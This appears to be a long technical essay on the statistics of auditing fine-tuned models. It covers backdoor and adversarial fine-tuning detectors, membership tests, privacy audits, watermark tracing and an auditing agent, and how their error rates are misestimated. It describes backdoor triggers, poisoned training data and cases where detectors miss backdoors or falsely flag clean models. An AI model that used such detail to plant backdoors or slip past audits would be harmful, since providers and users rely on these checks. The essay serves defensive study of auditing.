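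The false-accusation rate depends only on the test and the clean models, so one number covers the whole table apart from the adapters. The missed-violation rate varies from 12% to 100%, depending on what the attacker did. Bulut designed the page to catch the ".invalid" redirect, and it works best for that backdoor and close relatives. Even for these, detection depended on the amount of poisoned data. GPT-6 Astra caught 15 of 16 models when 22% of the training examples carried the backdoor, but only 11 of 16 when 4% did. All these detection rates exclude models that failed to learn their hidden rule. Such failures were rare for the main backdoor (one in 48) but common for the rules that the other AI model proposed (35 of 64).

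The result for adapters occurred because the most informative half of the page was empty, since it describes a part of the network that these adapters don't change. When GPT-6 Astra instead read a comparison of the two models' outputs on six ordinary tasks, it flagged 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters and one of the 48 clean ones. It also did slightly better on the full fine-tunes, with 46 of 47.

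Bulut checked that the flags depended on the evidence. GPT-6 Astra flagged none of the 47 backdoored models when the rows that showed the redirect were missing, but it flagged 41 when the same number of other rows were missing. It flagged one when the brief allowed the redirect.

The study also shows that a threshold's error rate can look too low when an auditor measures it on the models used to set the threshold. Bulut compared GPT-6 Astra with a simple script that looks for a new word in a host name or path. He had set the script's threshold at the lowest value that flagged no clean model in his development set, so its false-accusation rate there was necessarily 0%. The script flagged 26 of the 320 new clean models, or 8.1%.

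In a smaller check on a version of Gemma with 1 billion weights, GPT-6 Astra flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones. If the 27 were independent, the upper bound on the false-positive rate would be 10.5%, but they share three seeds, so the bound may be higher.

### Privacy audits

Researchers who audit differential privacy have trained models to measure error rates since at least 2020, and they use the rates to test a mathematical claim. A training method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record and any set S of possible results,

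```
Pr[ M(D) ∈ S ] ≤ e^ε × Pr[ M(D′) ∈ S ] + δ
```

A small ε means that one person's record can hardly affect the trained model. Developers normally derive ε from the amount of noise they add in training, but the derivation or the code may contain a mistake.

Now let S be the results that lead a membership test to conclude that a certain record was in the training data. The definition then says that the rate of correct detections (TPR) is at most e^ε times the rate of false detections (FPR), plus δ. Rearranged, the claim becomes something an auditor can check:

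```
ε ≥ ln( (TPR − δ) / FPR )
```

The auditor trains many models with the record and many without, and counts the detections in each group. The auditor then replaces TPR with its Clopper-Pearson lower bound and FPR with its upper bound, which gives a lower bound on ε. If this bound is higher than the ε the developer claims, the auditor rejects the claim. At a 95% confidence level, the auditor should reject a correct implementation at most 5% of the time.

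In *Auditing Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2020), Jagielski, Ullman and Oprea used 500 runs per dataset and 99% confidence. They trained a separate batch of models to choose the threshold. For a small network trained on shopping records, with a claimed ε of 4, their best attack showed only that ε was at least 0.46. The attack may have been too weak, or the training may have been more private than claimed.

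The number of runs also limits what such an audit can show. Suppose the membership test is perfect, with 500 correct detections and no false ones. The zero-failure formula, with 0.5% for each of the two rates, still gives an upper bound of 1.05% on the false detection rate, so the audit can't show that ε is above 4.54. Showing that ε is at least 8 would take about 15,800 runs per dataset, even with a perfect test.

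In *Debugging Differential Privacy* (2022), Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues used the method to refute a published claim. The developers of Backpropagation Clipping, a training method, had released code that was supposed to give an ε of 0.21 on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits. Tramèr and colleagues trained 100,000 models on MNIST and another 100,000 on MNIST plus one mislabelled image. The test detected the image in 4,922 of the models trained on it and in 174 of the others. An ε of 0.21 would allow a ratio of about 1.2 between the two rates, but the observed ratio was 28. After allowing for chance, they concluded that ε was above 2.79, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰. The cause was a bug that made the added noise too small by a factor equal to the batch size.

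The researchers had used 26,000 other models to choose the image and 2,000 more to choose the threshold, and they discarded all of these before the count. They note that 1,000 models would have been enough to reject the claim with 99% confidence, which by their estimate would take about eight hours on one GPU. A claim that is wrong by a wide margin takes little computation to refute. But failing to reject the claim would not have confirmed it, because the definition covers every possible record and they had tested only one.

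Dorseuil and colleagues found that several influential privacy audits tried many thresholds on the same scores and reported the one with the highest lower bound. To measure the effect, they simulated 10,000 audits of a correct mechanism at each of several settings, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. In the setting with the highest real rate, that rate rose from 1.8% with 100 scores per group to 8.9% with 1,000 and 19.4% with 10,000.

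They also repeated earlier audits with valid methods. The largest change was for *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2023), where the average lower bound for a claimed ε of 1 fell from 0.54 to 0.04. Part of the drop is because the valid methods are conservative, with false-alarm rates all below 0.5% in the simulations. The simplest remedy is to choose the threshold using a separate set of models, as Jagielski and colleagues and Tramèr and colleagues had already done. Dorseuil and colleagues use the same runs more efficiently by splitting the scores into five parts and using each part in turn to choose the threshold for the other four, with a stricter confidence level to account for the five attempts.

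### One run instead of hundreds

Steinke, Nasr and Jagielski (2023), in *Privacy Auditing with One (1) Training Run*, found a way to audit privacy without repeated training. The auditor prepares many canaries and tosses a coin for each to decide whether it goes into the training data. After a single run, the auditor guesses the result of each toss from the trained model, and may skip the difficult ones. If ε is small, the model can't reveal much about any one coin. Ignoring δ, the number of correct guesses out of r is no more likely to be high than a draw from

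```
Binomial( r, e^ε / (e^ε + 1) )
```

With an ε of 1, each guess is right at most 73% of the time. An auditor who makes 1,000 guesses would get 760 or more right with a probability of at most about 2%, so a higher score is strong evidence against the claim. The guesses all depend on one model, but Steinke and colleagues proved that the bound holds anyway. They tried the method on an image classifier with a claimed ε of 4, with access to the weights during training, and showed that ε was at least 1.8. (They also chose the number of guesses after seeing the scores. When Dorseuil and colleagues repeated the experiment for a claimed ε of 1, a valid choice lowered the bound from 0.55 to 0.36.)

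*How Well Can Differential Privacy Be Audited in One Run?* (Keinan, Shenfeld and Ligett, 2025) explains what a single run can't reveal. One example is an algorithm that publishes its entire input with 1% probability and otherwise publishes nothing. It isn't private at all, but a single run looks safe 99% of the time. A one-run audit also misses an algorithm that exposes one random person per run, because the auditor must guess about many people to reach any confidence. In practice the biggest obstacle is interference, where the effects of many canaries mix in the same model and become hard to separate.

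*Detectability without Interference* (2026) describes a method that reduces the interference by selecting canaries with little influence on one another. The method improved on earlier ways of making canaries, but its audits still found less than audits with many runs.

The method doesn't help a customer whose test is an exam score. It works because the auditor tosses the coins and differential privacy limits what anyone can infer from a model about each one. Nothing similar limits how much an exam score can vary between honest runs, and a single run will probably miss a rare collapse in training.

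### The cost for larger models

Bulut trained and checked all 1,520 models in 38.5 hours on one Apple workstation, or about 91 seconds each. The table's estimates for larger models are based on a 3-billion-weight model, for which one adapter-training pass through 10,000 examples would take two and a half hours at the speed Liao and colleagues measured on one A100 chip. The estimates rest on the assumption that the time grows in proportion to the number of weights.

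| Weights | One run | 59 runs (below 5%) | 299 runs (below 1%) | 2,995 runs (below 0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 2.5 chip-hours | 146 | 740 | 7,400 |
| 70 billion | 58 chip-hours | 3,400 | 17,000 | 170,000 |
| 1 trillion | 820 chip-hours | 49,000 | 250,000 | 2.5 million |

At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, showing that the error rate is below 1% would cost about $1,500 for the smallest model, $35,000 for the middle one and $500,000 for the largest. Training on many examples at once would lower these costs. Many of the largest models also use only part of their weights for each token, which lowers their cost further. A customer who wants a 1% bound would still have to pay for 299 honest jobs to check one.

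Training many honest models rarely makes sense for a single order. It could make sense for a regulator, or for a marketplace where thousands of customers order fine-tunes with the same base model and settings, because those customers could share one set of honest models. An error rate estimated on smaller models may not carry over to the larger model.

Estimating the rate of missed violations takes additional computing, because each way of cheating needs its own runs. Bulut estimated the rates for most of the other backdoors from 12 to 16 models each. If an auditor wanted 299 runs for each of five kinds of backdoor, a 70-billion-weight model would need another 86,000 chip-hours.

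## Counting models, not queries

Training hundreds of honest models is expensive, but most other parts of an audit are cheap to repeat. In *Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, the average fine-tune cost $120 and a simple audit of it cost about $1. Auditors therefore tend to test a few models many times, with new prompts, texts or random seeds for the generated answers. This measures how much the result varies for one model, but not how much it would vary if the trainer had trained again, which also affects an honest trainer's risk of being accused.

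### The "bad" model

Zhang, Das and colleagues use a thought experiment about an unlucky model to show how much the two kinds of variation can differ. In it, an unseen text x gets a loss of 0 in half of all honest training runs and 1 in the rest, while other unseen texts always get 1. A loss below 0.5 counts as proof of training.

In the grid below, each row is a training run and each column is an unseen text.

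```
          x     y1    y2    y3   ...   y999
run 1     0     1     1     1    ...   1
run 2     1     1     1     1    ...   1
run 3     1     1     1     1    ...   1
run 4     0     1     1     1    ...   1
```

The false-accusation rate is the share of zeros in the first column, over all the runs the developer might have done. An auditor who has only the released model sees a single row and can count only the zeros in the rest of that row.

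```
wanted:    Pr over training runs f   [ loss(f, x) < 0.5 ]  =  1/2
measured:  Pr over other texts y     [ loss(f, y) < 0.5 ]  =  0
```

If 999 other texts produce no false alarm, the exact binomial bound on the false-alarm rate is below 0.3%. Testing more texts would lower the bound further, but the true rate would still be 50%. Ten honest retrainings would almost certainly expose the problem, because the chance that all ten give x a loss of 1 is 1 in 1,024.

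This is why Zhang, Das and colleagues accept membership tests in research settings, where the researcher knows the training data and can retrain without x. Ranking a randomly drawn x against its alternatives also avoids the problem. The coin toss is a made-up example, but for many of the training records Hayes and colleagues studied, the verdict was about as unpredictable as a coin toss from one run to the next.

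### One fine-tuned model, many detector settings

*Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez et al., 2024) describes a test for whether someone fine-tuned a model on text from another company's chatbot. The chatbot's owner watermarks its output. At each position, a secret key and the last few tokens determine a "green list" containing a quarter of the vocabulary, and the chatbot favours tokens on that list. A model fine-tuned on this text picks up a slight preference for the same tokens.

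The null hypothesis is that the suspect did not train on the watermarked text, so a false accusation is a Type-1 error. Under this hypothesis, each scored token is green with probability 1/4, and the number of green tokens among N follows Binomial(N, 0.25). The owner can therefore calculate a p-value without training any models.

The formula fails if the suspect's model copies from its prompt. The owner prompts the model with watermarked text to bring out the trace, and a model that repeats part of that text also repeats its green tokens. Sander and colleagues therefore skip any token that follows a sequence already in the prompt, and they score each distinct sequence only once.

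To check the p-values, the researchers needed models that had not trained on watermarked text. Their p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.29. The researchers used one clean model and varied the detector, rather than fine-tuning many clean models, "to save computation and memory". When they scored only the model's answers, they used three secret keys and ten sets of questions. When they scored its next-token predictions, which requires more access, they used eight watermark settings with three batches of text each.

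| What the owner scores | Mean p-value with the skipping rules | Mean p-value without them |
|---|---|---|
| Next-token predictions | 0.46 ± 0.27 | 0.053 ± 0.12 |
| Answers only | 0.42 ± 0.30 | below 10⁻³⁰ |

The check showed that without the skipping rules, an owner who scored the answers would have accused an innocent trainer with apparent near-certainty. But it shows only that the rules work for one model, and how much a model copies from its prompt can depend on its fine-tuning. Fernandez (2025), whose doctoral thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, covers the same experiment, concedes that varying the detector on one model is "not sufficient on its own" to prove that the p-values are right, and treats the results as partial evidence.

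Twenty-four p-values are too few to check the extreme results. If they are uniformly distributed, the lowest is about 4% on average. Sander and colleagues report detections with p-values of 10⁻⁵ and below, so the owner has to trust the binomial formula for those.

### Two false alarms on one checkpoint

The behaviour test by Richter and colleagues uses a series of bets to compare two models' scores on some behaviour, such as toxicity. An imaginary gambler starts with a stake of 1 and bets on each batch that a small neural network can tell the two sets of scores apart. If the models behave identically, the gambler's expected wealth never rises above 1, so the chance that the gambler's actual wealth ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20. The auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the wealth reaches 20, which limits the Type-1 error rate to 5% however long the test runs.

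To measure how often false alarms occur in practice, Richter and colleagues compared models with themselves. They generated two sets of outputs, with different random seeds, from each of ten checkpoints of a Llama 3 model they had fine-tuned on unsafe answers. Any rejection was therefore a false alarm. With 24 tests per checkpoint, the fourth checkpoint had a false-alarm rate of 8% and the other nine had 0%.

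The fourth checkpoint produced two false alarms in 24 tests, and the others produced none in 216. The pooled rate is 0.8%, with an upper bound of 2.6% if all 240 tests were independent and equally likely to raise a false alarm. For the fourth checkpoint alone, the upper bound is 24%. We can't tell from these data whether that checkpoint really was worse, because two false alarms assigned at random would fall on the same checkpoint about one time in ten.

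The guarantee is better evidence than the number of tests, because it holds for each checkpoint separately. Without it, 240 tests would be weak evidence about fine-tuned models in general, because the random seeds changed only the generated text and the checkpoints appear to be successive snapshots of a single fine-tuning run.

(Even for a single model, 24 tests are few. In another experiment, one model that should have passed failed 3 of 24 tests at two tolerance settings. Richter and colleagues put the probability of this at no more than 8.6%, but that is the figure for exactly three failures. For three or more it is 11.6%.)

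### An auditing agent and five benign models

*Detecting Adversarial Fine-tuning with Auditing Agents*, by Sarah Egler, John Schulman and Nicholas Carlini, describes an AI agent that screens customers' fine-tunes for a provider. The agent, Claude Sonnet 4, can read and summarise the training data, question the model before and after fine-tuning, write code, and run a benchmark of 330 harmful requests. It then gives a risk score from 0 to 10, and a score at or above a threshold counts as a finding of harmful fine-tuning. The null hypothesis is that the fine-tune is benign.

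They tested the agent on models they had fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. Eight of the fine-tunes were attacks from the research literature, chosen because they are hard to spot in the data. Some taught the model to obey harmful requests written in a cipher or accompanied by a certain system prompt. Others hid a few bad examples among many good ones, trained on insecure code (with or without a trigger), or used number sequences written by a misaligned model. The five benign fine-tunes used two general instruction datasets, questions about proteins and disease, text in Kashmiri, and insecure code written for teaching.

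The study includes more than 1,400 audits. With the full set of tools, the agent detected 56.2% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%. Both figures come from 260 audits, 20 for each of the 13 models. Of these, 100 were audits of benign models, so the 1% rate represents one false alarm on one benign model.

The detection rate depends heavily on that audit. With a threshold strict enough to clear all 100 benign audits, it falls from 90 of 160 to 10 of 160 (6.2%). The comparison between sets of tools is just as sensitive to the threshold. Without the tool for running code, the detection rate was 4.2% at 1% false positives, but at 5% false positives the two sets of tools were almost level (59.5% and 60.1%).

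If the 100 benign audits were independent, one false alarm would give an upper bound of 4.7% on the false-alarm rate. But high scores often resulted from features of the benign models themselves. The agent rated the protein model as risky because it mistook the model's answers for false medical information. The Kashmiri model sometimes failed to refuse harmful requests, and the teaching examples did contain insecure code. Repeated audits of the same model are likely to run into the same features.

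A provider that screens thousands of customers wants to know how the agent will treat the next benign fine-tune, and the study has five observations on that question. At the chosen threshold, the agent did not regularly flag any of the five models. By the zero-failure bound, up to 45% of benign fine-tunes could still be ones it would flag most of the time. This bound assumes that the five are a random sample of what customers order, but the team picked some of them to be difficult.

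Egler and colleagues also tried a second agent that reads ten audits of the same model, investigates further and gives one final score. With a simpler set of tools, this raised the detection rate at zero false positives from 5.6% to 49.4%. Combining audits can remove much of the chance variation between them, but not the error caused by a feature of the model that misleads all ten. The false-positive rate was again measured on the same five benign models.

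### What repeated audits are worth

In a recent set of fine-tunes, results varied more between training seeds than between judges. *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports how often Llama-3.1-8B complied with harmful requests after fine-tuning on Alpaca, a harmless instruction dataset. With three training seeds, the rates were 59.0%, 34.4% and 47.2%. When a different AI model judged the same answers, no rate changed by more than 2.8 percentage points.

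The published percentages are consistent with a test of 288 requests, for which the sampling error on each rate is about 3 points. The standard deviation between the three models is about 12 points. Testing each model on thousands more requests would reduce the sampling error but not the variation between models.

(New seeds may not be enough if the auditor reuses them. On a second dataset, Dolly, the same three seeds gave 57.6%, 34.0% and 44.1%, in the same order and close to the same values. This could be a coincidence, since a third dataset did not follow the pattern, but fresh seeds for each dataset would avoid the question.)

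In general, suppose an auditor tests k honest models m times each and records a 1 for every false alarm and a 0 otherwise. The variance of a single result has two parts:

```
total variance = variance between models + variance within a model

ρ = variance between models / total variance
```

If ρ is 0, all honest models have the same false-alarm rate, and a repeated audit is as good as a new model. If ρ is 1, every audit of a given model has the same outcome, and repeating it adds nothing. The variance of the overall false-alarm rate is

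```
Var = (between)/k + (within)/(k × m)
    = (total)/(k × m) × [ 1 + (m − 1)ρ ]
```

Survey statisticians call the factor in square brackets the design effect. They meet the same problem when they interview many people in each of a few villages. Dividing the number of audits by the design effect gives the number of independent audits that would be equally precise.

The benign half of the agent study has five models with 20 audits each. If ρ is 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5 = 10.5, so the 100 audits provide as much information as 100/10.5, or about 10, independent audits.

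| Honest models | Audits of each | Total audits | Worth if ρ = 0.1 | Worth if ρ = 0.5 | Worth if ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 34 | 9.5 | 5.5 |
| 5 | 1,000 | 5,000 | 50 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 71 | 33 | 22 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Any number of audits of the same k models is worth at most k/ρ independent audits, which is 10 for five models and a ρ of 0.5. Ten independent audits with no false alarms give an upper bound of 26% on the false-alarm rate, whereas treating all 100 audits as independent gives 4.7%.

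The value of 0.5 is an assumption. Nobody can estimate ρ from the agent study's false alarms at the chosen threshold, because there was only one. For yes-or-no results, an estimate needs the chance q that a second audit flags an honest model that a first audit has flagged. If p is the overall false-alarm rate, then

```
ρ = (q − p) / (1 − p)
```

*Localize-and-Detect* (2026), which presents a method for finding models that someone has poisoned to give biased answers on a particular task, reports enough false alarms for a rough estimate of ρ. The method flagged one, two and one of 48 clean models under three random seeds, and three of the four flags fell on the same model. Each flag has two companion results, from the same model under the other two seeds, and six of these eight were also flags. So q is 75%, p is 2.8% (4 of 144) and ρ is about 0.74. The design effect is then 2.5, so the 144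 results carry about as much information as 58 independent ones, not many more than the 48 models.

A single word, "record", caused the repeated false alarm. Fine-tuning had taught that model a task in which almost every answer contains the word, and the base model never used it in that task. The method can't distinguish such a word from planted bias unless the auditor knows which tasks the trainer used. Running the method a hundred more times on this model would produce close to a hundred more false alarms.

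A small ρ matters too when m is large. The same formula applied to the two false alarms of Richter and colleagues gives a ρ of only about 0.035, but with 24 tests per checkpoint the design effect is already 1.8. (Two false alarms are far too few for a reliable estimate.)

None of this makes repeated audits a waste of money. For a fixed budget, the most precise design audits each model m times, where

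```
m = √( (cost of training / cost of one audit) × (1 − ρ)/ρ )
```

If a fine-tune costs $120, an audit costs $1 and ρ is 0.5, the best number of audits per model, m, is about 11. Twenty is therefore a reasonable choice at these prices, provided the auditor still counts 100 audits of five models as a sample of five.

### When one model is enough

One could object that every audit concerns one particular model. The customer wants a verdict on the model the provider returned, so the results other training runs would have produced may seem irrelevant.

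The objection is correct when an honest provider would have to serve one particular set of weights. A regulator checking whether the public still gets the model it certified can compare against those weights. If the provider is honest, only the generated text varies, so repeated queries to that model measure the right error rate. The same is true for a customer checking which open model a provider is serving.

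Counting queries fails when honest conduct means training a new model. For any single model in the "bad" model example, the test on x is wrong either every time or never. To know which, the auditor would have to know whether the developer trained on x, which is what the audit is supposed to find out. Before the verdict, the auditor can know only the average error rate over the models that honest training might have produced.

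One model can also be enough when the randomness comes from the auditor's draw, such as the secret key in the watermark test. If a model never saw the watermarked text, the green lists are effectively random for it, however it was trained. Trying new keys on one clean model therefore repeats the relevant draw, which makes the check by Sander and colleagues stronger than it first looks. The check still can't show that the skipping rules work for a model that copies in some other way.

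The key gives no such protection against missed violations, because the strength of the trace depends on what the model learned. Sander and colleagues fine-tuned one model for each proportion of watermarked data, and their error bars show the variation between ten batches of text. When 5% of the training data carried the watermark, an owner with access to the next-token probabilities could detect it at a p-value below 10⁻⁵. It is unknown how often a second model trained the same way would show as strong a trace.

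An auditor can also apply a valid guarantee to the wrong claim. The 5% limit of Richter and colleagues covers models whose behaviour has not changed. At the strictest tolerance, which allowed only as much difference as a change of sampling settings produces, their test always flagged all five Llama 3 models that they had fine-tuned on ordinary language tasks. The flags were correct, because the models' toxicity had changed. But a customer who treated a flag as proof of tampering would have accused the trainer in all five cases, even though the training was done as intended.

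## Error rates that do not carry over to the model under audit

An auditor can correctly measure an error rate on a reference population of honest models and still have the wrong rate for the model under audit. The exact bound from 59 runs without a failure covers only models trained the same way as the reference population. If a provider uses a different learning rate, base model or kind of data, its models come from a different distribution and the bound doesn't apply to them, even if the auditor does ten times as many runs with the original recipe.

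### A clean model with a lower learning rate

*A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a test that looks for backdoors in a fine-tuned model without running it. The auditor needs the base model and a handful of clean fine-tunes of it. The test subtracts the weights of one clean fine-tune from the suspect's weights and measures how strongly the difference acts on each token in the vocabulary. It converts each measurement into a standard score, the number of standard deviations above the average for pairs of clean models. Tokens from a trigger phrase tend to get extreme scores. The test statistic is the highest score in the layers examined, and the threshold is the highest value of that statistic among clean models that Khilar kept out of the averages. The null hypothesis is that the fine-tune is clean, so flagging a clean one is a Type-1 error.

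Khilar reports that the test flagged every backdoor in the study. It also flagged two clean models trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which scored 1.06 and 1.05 times the threshold. Khilar points out that, until then, the measured false-positive rate had come entirely from models trained with one recipe.

A simplified calculation suggests the reason. All fine-tunes of one base model change its weights partly in the same way. Call the shared change c and the part peculiar to each run e. Subtracting one clean model from another cancels c if both used the same recipe, but not if the suspect moved only a quarter as far:

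```
same recipe:             (c + e₁) − (c + e₂)    =  e₁ − e₂
quarter learning rate:   (c/4 + e₁) − (c + e₂)  =  e₁ − e₂ − (3/4)c
```

The leftover c looks like an unusual change, although only the learning rate caused it. Khilar's repair is to rescale each model's changes to the typical size for clean models before the subtraction. With that step, the test flagged none of the six clean models, down from two, and still caught all the backdoored models in the same run. The repair is believable because it addresses the cause of the false alarms. The count adds little evidence, since no false alarms in six models is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 39%, and the six include the two that exposed the problem.

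Clean fine-tunes on an unrelated task worked as well as clean fine-tunes on the suspect model's own task. With either set, the method identified part of the trigger phrase in all six backdoored models. An auditor would have had trouble predicting that the learning rate mattered but the task did not.

For one of the three architectures, Qwen2.5-0.5B, the threshold was set from a single held-out clean model. By the 1/(n + 1) rule, the next honest model could exceed it half the time. For that particular threshold, the 95% upper bound on the false-accusation rate is 95%, so the absence of false alarms on Qwen guarantees almost nothing. The weakest Qwen backdoor scored only 1.34 times the threshold. Elsewhere in the study, the highest scores of two clean models in the same part of the network differed by a factor of 2.3 to 3.0. Those figures are for single layers, not the overall maximum, but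 they suggest that another clean model could easily have put the threshold above that backdoor.

### Adapter size and model size

*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) tested a simpler statistic on adapters for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights. The statistic measures how unevenly an adapter's changes are spread over the parts of the network. Lelle set the threshold at the highest value among four clean adapters of rank 16, then applied that threshold to adapters of other ranks. An adapter's rank determines how many numbers it contains.

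| Adapter rank | Clean adapters flagged | Backdoored adapters flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 16 (source of the threshold) | 0 of 4 | 30 of 30 |
| 8 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| 32 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The auditor would accuse every honest trainer at rank 32 and clear every dishonest one at rank 8. The statistic's scale changed with rank, but within each rank it still separated the two groups perfectly. Lelle suggests a separate threshold for each rank, which is practical because the rank is listed in a file that comes with the adapter.

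As with Bulut's script, the zero in the top row was certain in advance. Four clean adapters are only enough to show that the false-accusation rate is at most 20% on average, and the 95% upper bound for this particular threshold is 53%. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a better procedure, choosing the threshold on one set of adapters and testing it on others with new seeds, which removes the bias from choosing a threshold on the test models. But the main experiments all use rank 16 on a single layer, so the resulting error rate applies only to new adapters trained with the same recipe.

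Lelle's statistic worked poorly on a larger Qwen model with 7 billion weights, even with a separate threshold. Its AUC fell from 1.00 (perfect separation) at the smaller size to 0.65. At the smaller size, a backdoor shifted the statistic by about 4.2 times the standard deviation among clean adapters. At the larger size, the shift was only 0.26 standard deviations, because changing the seed moved the statistic more than adding a backdoor did. If both groups followed bell curves, a test with a 5% false-accusation rate would catch over 99% of backdoors at the smaller size and about 8% at the larger. These figures are rough because both standard deviations come from only four clean adapters. More clean adapters would give the auditor a more accurate threshold, but the statistic would still separate clean from backdoored adapters poorly.

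On a Llama model with 1 billion weights, the same statistic was close to useless for telling three clean adapters from three backdoored ones, while four others separated the two groups perfectly. A statistic unrelated to the backdoors would separate them perfectly, in one direction or the other, 10% of the time by chance. Lelle lists ten statistics for this comparison and warns that the perfect scores may not hold in a larger sample.

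Lelle's other test runs the adapter on prompts with various opening phrases and looks for odd behaviour. Its thresholds worked without adjustment on both the larger Qwen model and the Llama model, which is good evidence that the test can detect this backdoor on other models. But the check on each model included only one clean adapter, so the false-accusation rate on these models is almost unknown.

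A change of training method can even reverse a test's results. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* (2026) reports a classifier with an AUC of 1.00 on adapters from one training method and 0.00 on adapters from another, where it ranked every pair in the wrong order. The meaning of the second result is somewhat uncertain because those adapters produced broken text, which one AI judge rated unsafe 99.4% of the time and another never rated unsafe.

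The largest body of evidence comes from TrojAI, a programme run by IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. Teams submitted backdoor detectors in rounds, and the organisers tested them on models that the teams hadn't seen. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which the organisers ran detectors from three image classification rounds on models from the other two. One team's detectors did well in the December 2020 round but poorly on models from the rounds before and after it. Another team's later entries carried over better, so the problem can shrink with exposure to more kinds of model. The programme concluded that analysing weights works best on small models with a reference set available and gets much worse on large, complex ones.

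Reese and colleagues also tried to find out which model settings make detectors fail. In one round, the settings they selected allowed about 900 million combinations, and they had about 300 models, or 0.00003% of the total. Training even a simple model took 5 to 10 hours on an A100 chip, so training one for every combination would take at least 4.5 billion chip-hours. If 300 clean models were a random sample of those that auditors meet, zero false alarms would put the average false-accusation rate below 1%, however many combinations exist. But nobody knows which mix of settings auditors will meet, and 300 models provide little information about any single combination.

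### Comparison texts from another period

Audits for undisclosed data often use a reference population of texts instead of models. Zhang, Das and colleagues argue that this gives the auditor a different probability from the one needed. Even an auditor who accepts that probability has to find texts that resemble the disputed text in everything except use in training.

For text the model was not trained on, a common choice is text written after the developer stopped collecting data. WikiMIA, a well-known benchmark for membership tests, compares Wikipedia text from before 2017 with text from after 2023, even though newer events can make the later text harder to predict.

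The effect on the error rate can be large. Suppose the model's loss on unseen new articles follows a bell curve, and the auditor sets the threshold so that the test wrongly flags 1% of them as training data. If unseen old articles have the same spread but an average loss one standard deviation lower, the auditor would still report a 1% error rate, but the test would wrongly flag 9% of the old articles. With a gap of two standard deviations, it would flag 37%.

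The auditor can check for this problem with little compute by training a simple classifier to separate the two groups of texts without access to the model under audit. If the classifier succeeds, the groups differ in some way unrelated to training. *FiMMIA* (2025) applies this check to recent text and image benchmarks and finds severe differences in most of them.

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, built a benchmark that passes the check. They used the OLMo 2 models, whose training data are public, and matched texts used in training with unused texts on wording and, where possible, on date and quality. They excluded unused texts if 20% or more of their 13-word sequences appeared in the training data. A classifier given only the words averaged an AUC of 0.50, the same as guessing. On these texts, the best of 18 membership tests averaged only 0.68. When Shi and colleagues deliberately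 mismatched the groups, AUCs changed by up to 0.42, more than twice the gap between the best test and guessing.

An auditor could match the dates more closely by comparing texts from just before and just after the developer's cutoff. Zhang, Das and colleagues discuss a study that did this with scientific papers from the months around the cutoff of OpenLLaMA, an open language model. Simple classifiers could not distinguish the two groups. But a cutoff of February 2023 is only the date of the newest data. If the developer had copied the archive of papers a year earlier, the training data would contain none of the papers from just before the cutoff, and the audit would miss the violation. The method also can't help the owner of an older text.

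### Similar texts that the developer did not use

Matching on date and style still leaves the problem of near-duplicates. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, took training records that a membership test had correctly identified and gathered similar records that had not been used in training, some from public datasets and some newly generated. The test often flagged these too, with a false-positive rate up to several thousand times its rate on the whole dataset. If the overall rate were 0.01%, three thousand times that would be 30%.

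This happens because a model that has learned a record tends to respond in nearly the same way to anything it represents similarly. Rezaei and Liu conclude that such tests can detect that the developer used a certain kind of record, but not which one. That may be enough to show that the developer of a face recognition model used pictures of a particular person, but it isn't enough for a publisher to show that a developer used its articles if a rival covered the same events in a similar way.

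They imagine the consequences in court. An auditor gives the judge a list of records that the developer supposedly used, along with the test's low false-positive rate. The developer responds with similar records that everyone agrees were not used, and the test flags many of them. The judge then dismisses the case. Dismissal seems too generous if the developer may pick the examples, since a set chosen to make the test fail is no more representative than the auditor's. It would be fairer to agree on how to choose similar records before anyone runs the test on them.

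Forensic science has had the same problem. In older studies of firearm matching, the gun that fired the ammunition was always among the candidates, and examiners made false matches 0.02% of the time. In a study without that guarantee, the rate was 1.5%.

### The base model as the only control

A negative control is a case that the auditor knows to be innocent, so the test should find nothing in it. The accused provider did fine-tune the model, so the auditor needs to know how the test treats honest fine-tunes on other data. The untouched base model is a convenient control because it needs no further training, but it shows only whether the test flags a model that was never fine-tuned.

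Khilar ranked all tokens by how strongly a fine-tune's changes acted on them, and the rankings from two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. An auditor who compared a suspect only with the base model would therefore mostly see changes that any fine-tune makes. In tests on three backdoored models, Khilar's method identified part of the trigger phrase in all three when results were standardised against clean fine-tunes, and in none when they were not.

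*CleanScore* (2026) describes another kind of control for audits of whether a model has trained on benchmark questions. To measure what such an audit misses, researchers fine-tuned models on a random 100 of 200 questions. Scores often fell on everything after fine-tuning, so comparing them with the base model's scores could hide the effect of the leaked questions. The researchers therefore compared scores on the trained and held-out questions within the same fine-tuned model. This removes changes that affect all questions equally, but the result still comes from one training run.

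The measured false-positive rate also depends on which honest fine-tunes are tested. The five benign models in the auditing-agent study included difficult cases, such as a model tuned on Kashmiri text, which makes them more informative than five easy ones. Even an honestly trained model may contain something that resembles a backdoor. TrojAI's organisers found that models can learn accidental shortcuts, such as associating cows with grass, and that an attacker might exploit these like planted triggers. A detector that finds such a shortcut has found a real weakness, but the auditor would be wrong to accuse the trainer of planting it.

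### Runs that went wrong

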